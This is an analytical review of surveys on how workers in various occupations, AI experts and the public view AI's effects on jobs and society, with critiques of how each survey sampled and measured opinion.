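Two other polls of lower-paid workers seem to show much more fear, mainly because of how they grouped the answers. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) covers a HarrisX poll of people earning under $50,000, in which 48% saw potential in AI and 52% were "fearful or unclear" about what it could do to their jobs. In the headline, Axios counts everyone who was unclear as feeling threatened. The New Republic describes a poll of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, an advocacy group, in which 62% worried that AI could affect their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them. That 62% could include a bus driver who worries only about a sister's programming job.

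### Tradespeople on AI at work

Good evidence about tradespeople is very scarce. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* counts 772,000 electricians in the United States, about one job in 200. The Ipsos survey, with 1,309 employed respondents, would therefore include about seven electricians. Surveys aimed at tradespeople avoid this problem, but they come from organizations that sell to the trades, and none of those below reports using a random sample.

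The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes safety codes for buildings and electrical work, surveyed 512 American workers online between October 27 and November 3, 2025. International Fire and Safety Journal's *NFPA Skilled Trades survey shows technology plans and workforce worries* (2026) reports that 68% expected AI and other new technology to have a tangible impact on their work in 2026. That impact could be good or bad, and could come from technology other than AI. Most of the specific effects they mentioned were welcome, such as less mundane work (38%) and quicker access to information on the jobsite (37%).

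Their main worries were about staffing. A shortage of qualified candidates was the biggest challenge for 53%, and 39% named keeping the workers they had. Concern about weaker safety codes averaged 6.4 out of 10. Respondents' priorities also differed from what they expected of their employers. New technology was the main focus that 35% expected from their organization, but only 26% wanted it to be. Training was the first choice of 29%, but only 17% expected it to come first.

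The sample for NFPA's *State of the Skilled Trades* included engineers, architects, government officials and people working in healthcare and education as well as tradespeople, so an architect who expects AI to change drafting counts toward the 68% just as a pipefitter does. 78% of respondents belonged to a professional organization or trade association, so the survey probably missed many people who work alone or for small contractors. NFPA sells a digital version of its codes with an AI assistant, which gives it a reason to present the trades as ready for AI.

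NFPA's next survey reached an even narrower group, 326 people at its own 2026 conference. Facilities Management Advisor's *AI and Training Are Top of Mind for Skilled Trade Workers* (2026) reports that 87% said technology had made their job easier over the past five years. Thirty-six percent reported more demand for labor connected with AI infrastructure, such as wiring data centers.

In December 2025, the toolmaker DEWALT (2026) surveyed more actual tradespeople, 1,730 in all, and combined their answers with those of 751 managers, designers and other decision-makers. Only 8% of the combined group said AI was part of their day-to-day work, but 90% believed it would be indispensable within five years, and 87% wanted trade schools to teach it. DEWALT announced these results alongside its own AI training program, and its American results don't include a figure for how many feared losing work.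 Employed voters in general seem less eager to learn. In March 2026, about six in ten told Fox News that learning to use AI was unimportant for their career.

Even the amount of AI use in construction is uncertain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts it at 44% of construction workers in the second quarter of 2026, more than five times DEWALT's 8%. But the 44% figure covers everyone in the industry, including estimators and office managers, and counts any use of generative AI for work. It was also down from 51% one quarter earlier, and a fall that large in three months is more likely to reflect a small sample than a real decline in use.

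BambooHR, which sells personnel software, provides the clearest answer on whether these workers expect AI to replace them. Its *Construction Labor Shortages Remain a Concern Despite Limited AI Disruption* (Sherrier, 2026) reports that more than 80% of construction respondents thought their skills protected them from losing their job to AI. Similarly, 65% of tradespeople in a 2024 survey by the home-repair marketplace Angi believed their job was safe from AI. The two surveys are too different to show that confidence has grown.

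Workers can be confident about AI and still feel insecure in their jobs. *Job insecurity* (Hayes and Northup, 2026) describes a 2025 survey by the payroll company ADP that asked workers around the world whether their job was safe from elimination for any reason. Of skilled task workers, 18% strongly agreed, compared with 30% of knowledge workers. *Only one in five workers feel like their jobs are safe* (Burleigh, 2026) gives figures of 15% for construction and 39% for finance and insurance. "Strongly agree" is a high bar, and the results are not specific to the United States, but they suggest that builders worry about keeping their jobs for reasons other than AI. In the BambooHR survey, 69% of construction leaders had changed staffing or pay because of material costs and supply problems.

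### The idea of the AI-proof trade

Many people outside the trades think trade jobs are safer from AI. In *76% believe blue collar jobs less likely to be replaced by AI*, Day reports a Harris Poll in which 76% of Americans said that jobs relying on hands-on or trade skills were less likely to be replaced by AI than other work. Because the question was comparative, someone who expects AI to take every job eventually, with plumbing last, could agree. Day's phrase "AI-proof" is therefore a stronger claim than respondents made.

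The same idea sometimes appears next to polls that did not test it. In January, Fox News (2026) published a poll on the pace and regulation of AI under a video captioned "Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence". The caption summarized the opinion of Ken Rusk, a former construction worker who writes career advice. None of the poll results in the article concerns blue-collar work.

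Voters also raise the trades without prompting. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked what people should do for a living if AI keeps taking over more work, and nearly 1,000 voters answered in their own words. Skilled trades were a common suggestion, as were jobs that depend on care and human connection.

Career surveys of young people are weak evidence that they are moving into the trades to escape AI, though they are often cited as such. HR Dive reports that 42% of Gen Z adults, and 37% of those with a bachelor's degree, either had a skilled trade or other blue-collar job or were trying to get one. But "blue-collar" covers a lot of ordinary first jobs, and a single survey can't show a change. In a Harris Poll, only 36% of Gen Z strongly agreed that the trades were a faster and cheaper route to a good career. The National Association of Home Builders'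 *Young Adults Report More Interest in the Construction Trades* (2026) reports growing interest among people aged 18 to 25, but the association's members badly need recruits, and it puts the cost of the labor shortage at about $11 billion a year.

Research on work tasks partly supports the public's view. Brookings finds that 84% of the 17.3 million people who build, design and maintain physical infrastructure work in occupations with below-average exposure to AI. But robots could be a greater threat to the trades than software. *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (Leanage and Mehdi, 2026) examined Canadian trades that require a certificate. All of them had relatively low exposure to AI, yet 20% of the people in them faced a high risk that machines would transform their work, compared with 13% in other occupations. The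 20% estimate is based on a 2016 survey of what people do at work, and the true figure could be between 14% and 27%.

A carpenter who is sure that AI won't replace carpenters may be thinking of chatbots, not robots. In BambooHR's survey, 48% of construction leaders thought autonomous machines and robots could meaningfully reduce the need for human labor within ten years. The published results don't show how many of their employees agreed.

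### Nurses and doctors

Surveys of healthcare workers are more numerous, and they separate fear of replacement from other worries. In the staffing company AMN Healthcare's *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025*, nurses who were familiar with AI chose their three main concerns from a list of ten. Patient safety came first with 45%, followed by a weaker connection with patients (40%) and a lack of empathy (36%). Job replacement came seventh with 26%, which is a sizable minority but slightly below the roughly 30% that each concern would have received if nurses had picked at random.

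Other surveys of nurses give similar results. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* (2026), the most common concern was the accuracy of AI's output (33%), ahead of a lack of human interaction (18%) and privacy (16%). In American Nurse Journal's *2025-2026 Trends Survey* (Gilmartin and Saver), which surveyed more than 1,000 nurses, the most common concern was a lack of human connection. Nurses who volunteer for such surveys may differ from those who don't, but a staffing company, a consultancy and a professional journal are unlikely to have all erred in the same direction.

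Many nurses also feel that they have no say in which AI tools their workplace adopts. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026), only 19% thought nurses had real influence over these decisions, while 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure. Their complaint is about management as much as technology, so better software would not necessarily resolve it.

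Advisory Board (2024) describes a poll of more than 2,300 nurses by the union National Nurses United. Half said their employer used algorithms to rate how sick patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of those nurses, 69% said the computer's rating differed from their own. The ratings depended on nurses entering records in real time, so a ward could look less demanding than it was if its nurses were too busy to type. The union opposes many uses of AI in hospitals and included its own members in the poll, so the percentages may not hold for all nurses.

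Being watched is a separate worry, and surveys of single professions seldom cover it. In a December 2022 survey, Pew Research Center found that 81% of American adults thought employees would feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to monitor them. The respondents included people who had never been monitored this way.

Doctors are much more positive about AI than the public. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February. Asked how more AI in their professional lives made them feel, 37% were more excited than concerned and 40% were equally excited and concerned, so at most 23% were mainly concerned. When Pew asked adults a similar question about daily life, 9% were more excited and 52% were more concerned. In the physician survey, 76% thought AI tools helped them care for patients, up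 from 65% in 2023.

Most of their AI use involves paperwork and reading, which may explain some of the goodwill. The most common uses were summarizing research (39%) and drafting care plans or progress notes (30%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. The share who expected AI to help with cognitive overload (having too much to keep in mind at once) rose from 48% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

Doctors worry more about loss of skill, but mostly on behalf of others. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the top two levels of concern about current medical students and residents losing skills to AI, compared with 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Doctors trained before AI have some reason to feel safer than students who may never learn to read a scan unaided. But most doctors' colleagues are about as experienced as they are, so experience doesn't explain why doctors worry more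 about their colleagues than themselves. Some must be underrating the risk to themselves or overrating it for others. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more likely to be concerned about their own skills (35%) than those with more than thirty (21%).

The association also reports that 88% were concerned about skill loss, but this includes people who were only "mildly" concerned. A third of the sample did not answer these questions. The report includes no result on job loss, so the survey can't show whether doctors fear replacement.

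Professionals also worry about liability, which has little to do with employment. If an AI system misses a tumor and the doctor relies on it, a court may hold the doctor responsible. When the physicians ranked seven regulatory measures by how much they would increase trust in AI, clear liability rules came first, with 31% choosing them as most important. British doctors share this worry. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* draws on a survey of 2,108 family doctors and on focus groups. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* lists professional liability first among their concerns, whether or not they used AI. Of the 597 who described their use, 57% used it to take notes and 28% to support clinical decisions. The American Nurses Association (2026) also warned of unclear liability and eroding professional judgment, though its report gives the shared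 opinion of nursing leaders, not survey results.

### Office workers, teachers, lawyers and writers

The best recent evidence on clerical and business jobs comes from SHRM, an association for human resources managers. In 2025 it asked 20,262 American workers to rate, on a slider from 0% to 100%, how likely their employer was to eliminate their current job within five years because generative AI had made it obsolete. It asked separately about automation in general. SHRM analyzed the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents.

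In those occupations, 39% of workers put the risk from generative AI at zero, and a clear majority put it at 10% or less. The median answer reached 20% in only five occupations, four of them in computing. Customer service representatives, human resources assistants and accountants were also among the fifteen most worried occupations, but most of their median answers were below 20%. Construction and building inspectors, whose work includes some office-like tasks, gave a median answer of at least 20% for automation in general.

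These answers show that many workers see almost no risk, far less than the headlines suggest. But the survey overrepresented some occupations, SHRM did not weight the answers, and a person who dismisses the question can leave the slider near zero without thinking about it.

Published surveys of teachers and lawyers have concentrated on AI use and accuracy, and the two results below do not measure fear of replacement. In a 2025 survey of 2,232 American public school teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 60% had used AI for work during the school year, and weekly users estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents used AI and about three-quarters were concerned about its accuracy. Courts may punish a lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case, so concern about accuracy is partly concern about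 liability.

Novelists are the exception to the pattern. In 2025 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. Of these, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. Writers who are angry about AI companies training on their books may have been more willing to take part. Novelists also have no employer and no supervising role to move into. Readers can buy a machine-written thriller without anyone's permission, whereas a hospital needs someone to be responsible for a diagnosis.

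### Which tasks workers want to hand over

A person can want AI to take over part of a job and dread it taking over the rest, so Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) asked workers about individual tasks. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, they surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks in their own work. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task completely, after considering whether they enjoyed it and whether losing it might threaten their job. AI experts separately rated whether AI could do each task.

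Workers leaned toward automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Creative workers were the most reluctant, rating automation favorably for only 17% of tasks in arts, design and media. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most commonly wanted an equal partnership with the machine. Among those who voiced concerns, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI and 23% mentioned losing their job. Nurses had roughly the same order of priorities.

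The researchers compared workers' wishes with the tasks that products from start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known Silicon Valley investor, could perform. About 41% of the matches between companies and tasks involved tasks that workers did not much want AI to take over, either because they preferred to keep them or because the technology was not ready. Workers were unenthusiastic about 54% of all tasks, so if the same cutoff applies to both figures, companies choosing at random would have matched workers' wishes less well. Many readers took the 41% figure as proof that the industry ignores workers, but start-ups appear to follow workers' wishes somewhat, perhaps because tedious tasks are also the easiest to sell a product for.

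The study covers tasks done on a computer, so it provides almost no information about the trades. It averaged about 14 workers per occupation, too few to describe any single profession reliably. The experts judged what AI could do in early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. A worker who wants AI to schedule appointments has not agreed to a smaller staff, although an employer might conclude otherwise.

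### Anthropic's 1,250 interviews

Surveys with fixed answers can't record mixed feelings very well. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, a study in which its chatbot Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for about 10 to 15 minutes each. The sample was 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. Claude planned the questions with the researchers, asked follow-ups and helped sort the answers into themes.

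Among the 1,000 general workers, 86% said AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. Yet 55% expressed anxiety about how it would affect their future, while 41% felt secure and thought some human skills were irreplaceable. Another finding was that 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, which could lead employees to understate their use to surveyors or managers.

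The combination of satisfaction and anxiety is plausible. A translator may appreciate a tool that halves the time a document takes and still wonder whether translators will be needed in ten years. An earlier Fox News poll found something similar, with employed voters considering AI good for their current job by 51% to 39% but bad for their long-term career goals by 48% to 43%.

However, the 55% is not comparable with Gallup's 18% or Ipsos's 6%. Claude and the researchers inferred anxiety from conversations, and anxiety about the future can concern pay, status or the quality of the work. People also have more time to bring up worries in a ten-minute interview about their future with AI than when they answer a one-line question.

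Anthropic recruited the participants through online platforms for paid research, and people who hate chatbots are unlikely to sign up for an interview with one. The largest groups worked in education, computing and the arts, so tradespeople barely appear, and some of the "general" workers were technical. Participants also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have made them more polite. They were not always accurate about their own habits. They described 65% of their use as working together with AI and 35% as handing tasks over to it, but in Anthropic's separate data on conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. Those conversations came from different people, so part of the difference may be real, but it is still a reason to be cautious when workers report that they do the work themselves.

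## Where AI experts and the public disagree

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. They expect larger benefits, but they are about as worried as everyone else about several specific harms. This difference of opinion doesn't mean that experts misunderstand the public, since an engineer can expect AI to benefit the country and still know that most people disagree.

### Pew's paired surveys

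In 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) defines the experts as people living in the United States who did work or research related to AI and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research meeting, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. The experts therefore probably included people who build AI models, apply them in business or study their effects on society.

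Pew Research Center surveyed a probability sample of adults but not of experts. For the expert survey, it invited 7,933 people whose email addresses it could find, and about 12% responded. Nobody knows the makeup of the AI profession well enough to weight the experts' answers, so the results describe only those who replied.

| Answer, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
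| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive impact on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
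| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public's uncertainty explains some of the gap on national impact. A third of adults expected AI to be equally good and bad for the country and 16% were unsure, compared with 23% and 6% of experts. But among people who took a side, 79% of experts and only 33% of the public expected a positive impact.

Experts answered separate questions about how AI would affect the way people do their jobs and the number of jobs. While 73% expected AI to improve the way people work, 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs in the country and 19% expected more. At least 12% of experts therefore expected both an improvement in how people work and fewer jobs. The public was more pessimistic about the number of jobs, with 64% expecting fewer.

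For some occupations, however, experts expected more job losses than the public did. Pew Research Center reports that 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. For lawyers, the figures were 38% and 23%. Experts also had a higher opinion of AI's current abilities, with 51% saying it would drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. Confidence in the technology can make someone more optimistic about the economy and also more likely to expect job losses in occupations such as truck driving.

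The public was more worried than experts about serious harm. Pew found that 35% of adults and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, while 18% of adults and 46% of experts thought this was unlikely. Pew didn't define major harm, so the answers aren't estimates of the risk of extinction.

Experts and the public agreed most about control. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In both groups, most people (56% of experts and about six in ten of the public) worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Fifty-five percent of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly.

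*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy preferences of economists, AI specialists and the public. The experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), which would cost far more.

### AI researchers and the British public

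University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024 and released the first results in 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 4,260 people in 92 countries who had recently written papers on AI. Some of the questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics, to allow comparison.

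When asked to choose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

Researchers and the British public agreed much less about AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. While 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives at all, fewer than 1% of researchers held that view.

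O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name, in their own words, their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

This last figure partly depends on how the research team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety". Adding these categories would raise the total from 3%, under a strict definition of existential risk, to at most 12%, under a loose definition of worry about powerful AI. The total could be lower than 12% because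 one answer could count toward up to three categories.

Asking people what worries them most is also different from asking how likely they think it is. Kestin and Soares describe a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The two surveys are therefore compatible, although people often cite them on opposite sides of an argument.

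O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and because the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Both are fair reasons to be cautious about the 5% figure. But a question that lets respondents choose only one worry understates concern about extinction, because it doesn't count people who rank extinction second.

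The UCL survey has other limits. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis included only 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 invited. More than three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organizations, so the results are weak evidence about company staff. The public sample was limited to Britain and answered in 2023, up to a year before the researchers did. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers based in Britain and the rest, which makes the use of a British-only public sample a less serious problem.

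### Seeing risks and benefits together

If experts and the public differ mainly about benefits, many experts should believe that AI is both very useful and very risky. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard tested this in a 2025 study, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, that compared 2,352 AI scientists with a sample of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

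| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent. If the positive group, like the ambivalent group, saw high benefits, about 62% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public. If skeptics saw high risks and few benefits, about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. Under these assumptions, scientists and the public were about equally likely to see AI as risky, and they disagreed almost entirely about whether it was useful.

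The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) measured how people weigh the risks and benefits of AI. 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the German public each rated 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from a set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100.

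| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risky to them personally | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Useful | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, perhaps because the list included several grim scenarios. Brauner and colleagues then calculated how closely each person's overall rating followed their ratings of risk and benefit. The formulas that fit best were

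experts: overall = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: overall = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit.

A point of benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as a point of risk for experts, and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. The direction of this finding is fairly secure, but the 3.2 is imprecise because there were so few experts. Allowing only for uncertainty in the weight on risk, the experts' true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.

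The difference in weights does not explain why the public was more negative, however. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) ≈ −20,

which is almost exactly the public's actual score. Experts gave risk less weight, but they also started from a lower baseline, and the two effects cancel out. The public was more negative because it saw more risk and less benefit in the scenarios themselves. By the experts' formula, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 13 of the 16 points between the two groups. By the public's formula, it accounts for about 14 of 20.

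The study also supports the finding about ambivalence. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). This link was much weaker among experts (−0.30), so an expert who thought AI was dangerous was more likely than a member of the public with the same view to also think it useful.

Brauner and colleagues recruited their 119 experts through professional contacts, public email lists and referrals. Of these, 77 were from Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English and the public in German, which could also have affected the ratings.

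### Surveys since 2024

Writers still rely on Pew's comparison of experts and the public, although AI has improved greatly since Pew surveyed the experts. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 used it to describe the gap between the two groups, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). None of the newer surveys pairs a probability sample of the public with a broad group of experts.

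*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared answers collected in 2025 from 76 people who develop or research AI and 212 members of the public. 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's current impact on society was negative. Looking ten years ahead, 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners had a favorable view, well below the 17% and 56% in Pew's survey.

This is not good evidence that experts have become more pessimistic. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology. Their public sample also had unusually strong opinions about copyright. In the survey, 90% opposed letting companies train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent. In a 2023 British poll that O'Donovan and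 colleagues cite, only 37% wanted companies to get explicit permission, although another 25% said they did not know. Like the other studies, Loakman and Lin's study found that practitioners are more positive than the public, but its percentages are unreliable.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. In that survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public panel expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The expert share was almost the same as in Pew's 2024 survey.

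The public figure probably reflects the panel more than the country. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society over the same period. People willing to keep making forecasts about AI may be unusually interested in it, and the two surveys may have offered different answer options. Experts and the public panel did agree on one social harm, with about two-thirds of each (68.4% and 66.7%) expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

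The panel's next survey, in May and June, shows that experts sometimes expect more harm than the public does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the public gave a 35% chance.

This is less surprising if experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, than the public does. Someone who doubts that AI will matter much has less reason to expect either a medical revolution or a disaster. In the spring survey, panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 was comparable to electricity. Among people who had also answered the year before, experts averaged 8.06 and the public 7.25. The German experts also thought the 71 scenarios were more likely to come true than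 the public did.

Surveys of different experts can produce much more alarming numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

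"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high number without expecting mass death. Even so, Saeri and colleagues' experts seem more worried than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies a chance of roughly 16% that any such event happens by 2031, which is lower than Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for a single type of risk.

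Part of the difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the panel's figures are medians. People who agree to spend several rounds rating AI's dangers may also take those dangers more seriously than most of their colleagues.

### Divisions among experts

The gap between male and female experts is almost as wide as some of the gaps between experts and the public. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure for experts was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, so the mix of men and women explains only a small part of the difference from the public's 17%. Among both men and women, experts were about three times as likely as the public to be positive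 (63% and 22% for men, 36% and 12% for women).

Women in the UCL survey were also twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% and 4%). Researchers have found AI systems that treat women worse than men, so female experts may have more reason to think about bias. Pew found a larger gap over trust, with 58% of male experts and 30% of female experts thinking AI would one day be good enough for them to trust it with important personal decisions. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain that gap.

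Experts' views differ most by employer when the question is about companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups were much closer on AI's impact on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be positive. Company experts may trust companies more because they know them better, because they depend on them for a salary, or because people who distrusted the companies never applied to work there. The survey can't separate these explanations.

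Company researchers were more relaxed than other researchers about some issues, but in the UCL survey they were more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% versus 7%). Hardly any of them named harm to the environment.

Researchers also disagree about where AI is heading. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

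Experts are so divided that any figure for "what experts think" depends on which experts a survey reaches. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential, and that different wordings of a question can produce substantially different forecasts. The 2023 survey and the Delphi study may have attracted worried people instead. Everyone in these samples chose to reply, so researchers without strong opinions about AI's future are probably missing from most of them.

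### Are the people closest to AI less certain about it?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that people's certainty about a technology depends on their distance from it. Those who produce the knowledge behind it have doubts because they have seen tests fail and know which results are shaky. People one step away, such as managers and users committed to the technology, learn the results but not the doubts, and are the most certain. Outsiders and opponents are also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

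O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their survey supports the idea because researchers had a much wider range of hopes and fears than the few prominent voices in the public debate. But opinions can vary widely even when nobody is uncertain, as they would if 4,000 researchers each felt completely sure that a different danger was the greatest. The survey also didn't include a group one step away from the research, such as investors or executives, so it couldn't show whether they were more certain than researchers.

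Some of its results even suggest the opposite. About half the researchers called a technology "inevitable" even though nobody had defined it for them.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across their questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is imminent.

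This looks like the trough if company heads count as one step away from the technology, since they raise money and manage researchers instead of running experiments. But they also see unreleased models that most academics don't, which arguably puts them closer to the technology. People can also predict an earlier date without being more certain of it.

In Pew's survey, 9% of experts were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 33% of the public. This fits the outer side of MacKenzie's curve, where outsiders have more doubts than committed insiders. It also fits the simpler idea that people become more certain as they learn more.

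Telling the two ideas apart would require a survey in which researchers who train AI models, managers and investors who depend on those models, and members of the general public all forecast when the same event will happen. Each person would give a range of dates, and a wider range would mean more uncertainty. If MacKenzie is right, the managers and investors would give the narrowest ranges.

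## How people misjudge what others think

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, but they may or may not know this. Their beliefs about what the public thinks are second-order beliefs, which can be accurate even when the experts disagree with the public. A pessimistic expert who thinks that half the country is optimistic is closer to the public's view than an optimistic expert who knows that few Americans are, but has a much less accurate idea of public opinion.

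### Measuring the error

Researchers usually ask people to estimate the share of a population that holds an opinion, then compare the estimate with a poll:

error = estimated share − actual share.

Suppose AI insiders guess, on average, that 30% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew found 52% in June 2026, so the error in this invented example is 30 − 52 = −22 percentage points. The minus sign means the insiders underestimate concern.

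An average guess can be accurate even when the individual guesses are far off. If the true figure is 52%, and half the insiders guess 32% while the other half guess 72%, their average guess is exactly right, but every one of them is off by 20 points.

The guess and the poll must also be about the same question. If an insider guesses that 60% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, the guess is 5 points too high compared with Quinnipiac's March poll and 21 points too high compared with Gallup's, which offered a middle answer. A claim like "people are terrified of AI" doesn't give a percentage, so its error can't be calculated this way.

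### How researchers detect projection

Projection means assuming that others share one's own opinion more than they do. To detect it, researchers check whether people's guesses vary with their own views. Suppose that 20% of the insiders in the example are mainly concerned themselves and guess 62%, while the other 80% guess 22%. The average guess is still 30% (0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 22), but the concerned insiders guess 10 points too high and the rest 30 points too low, which is the pattern projection would produce. If everyone guessed 30% whatever their own view, the average error would be the same, but a shared stereotype of the public would explain it better.

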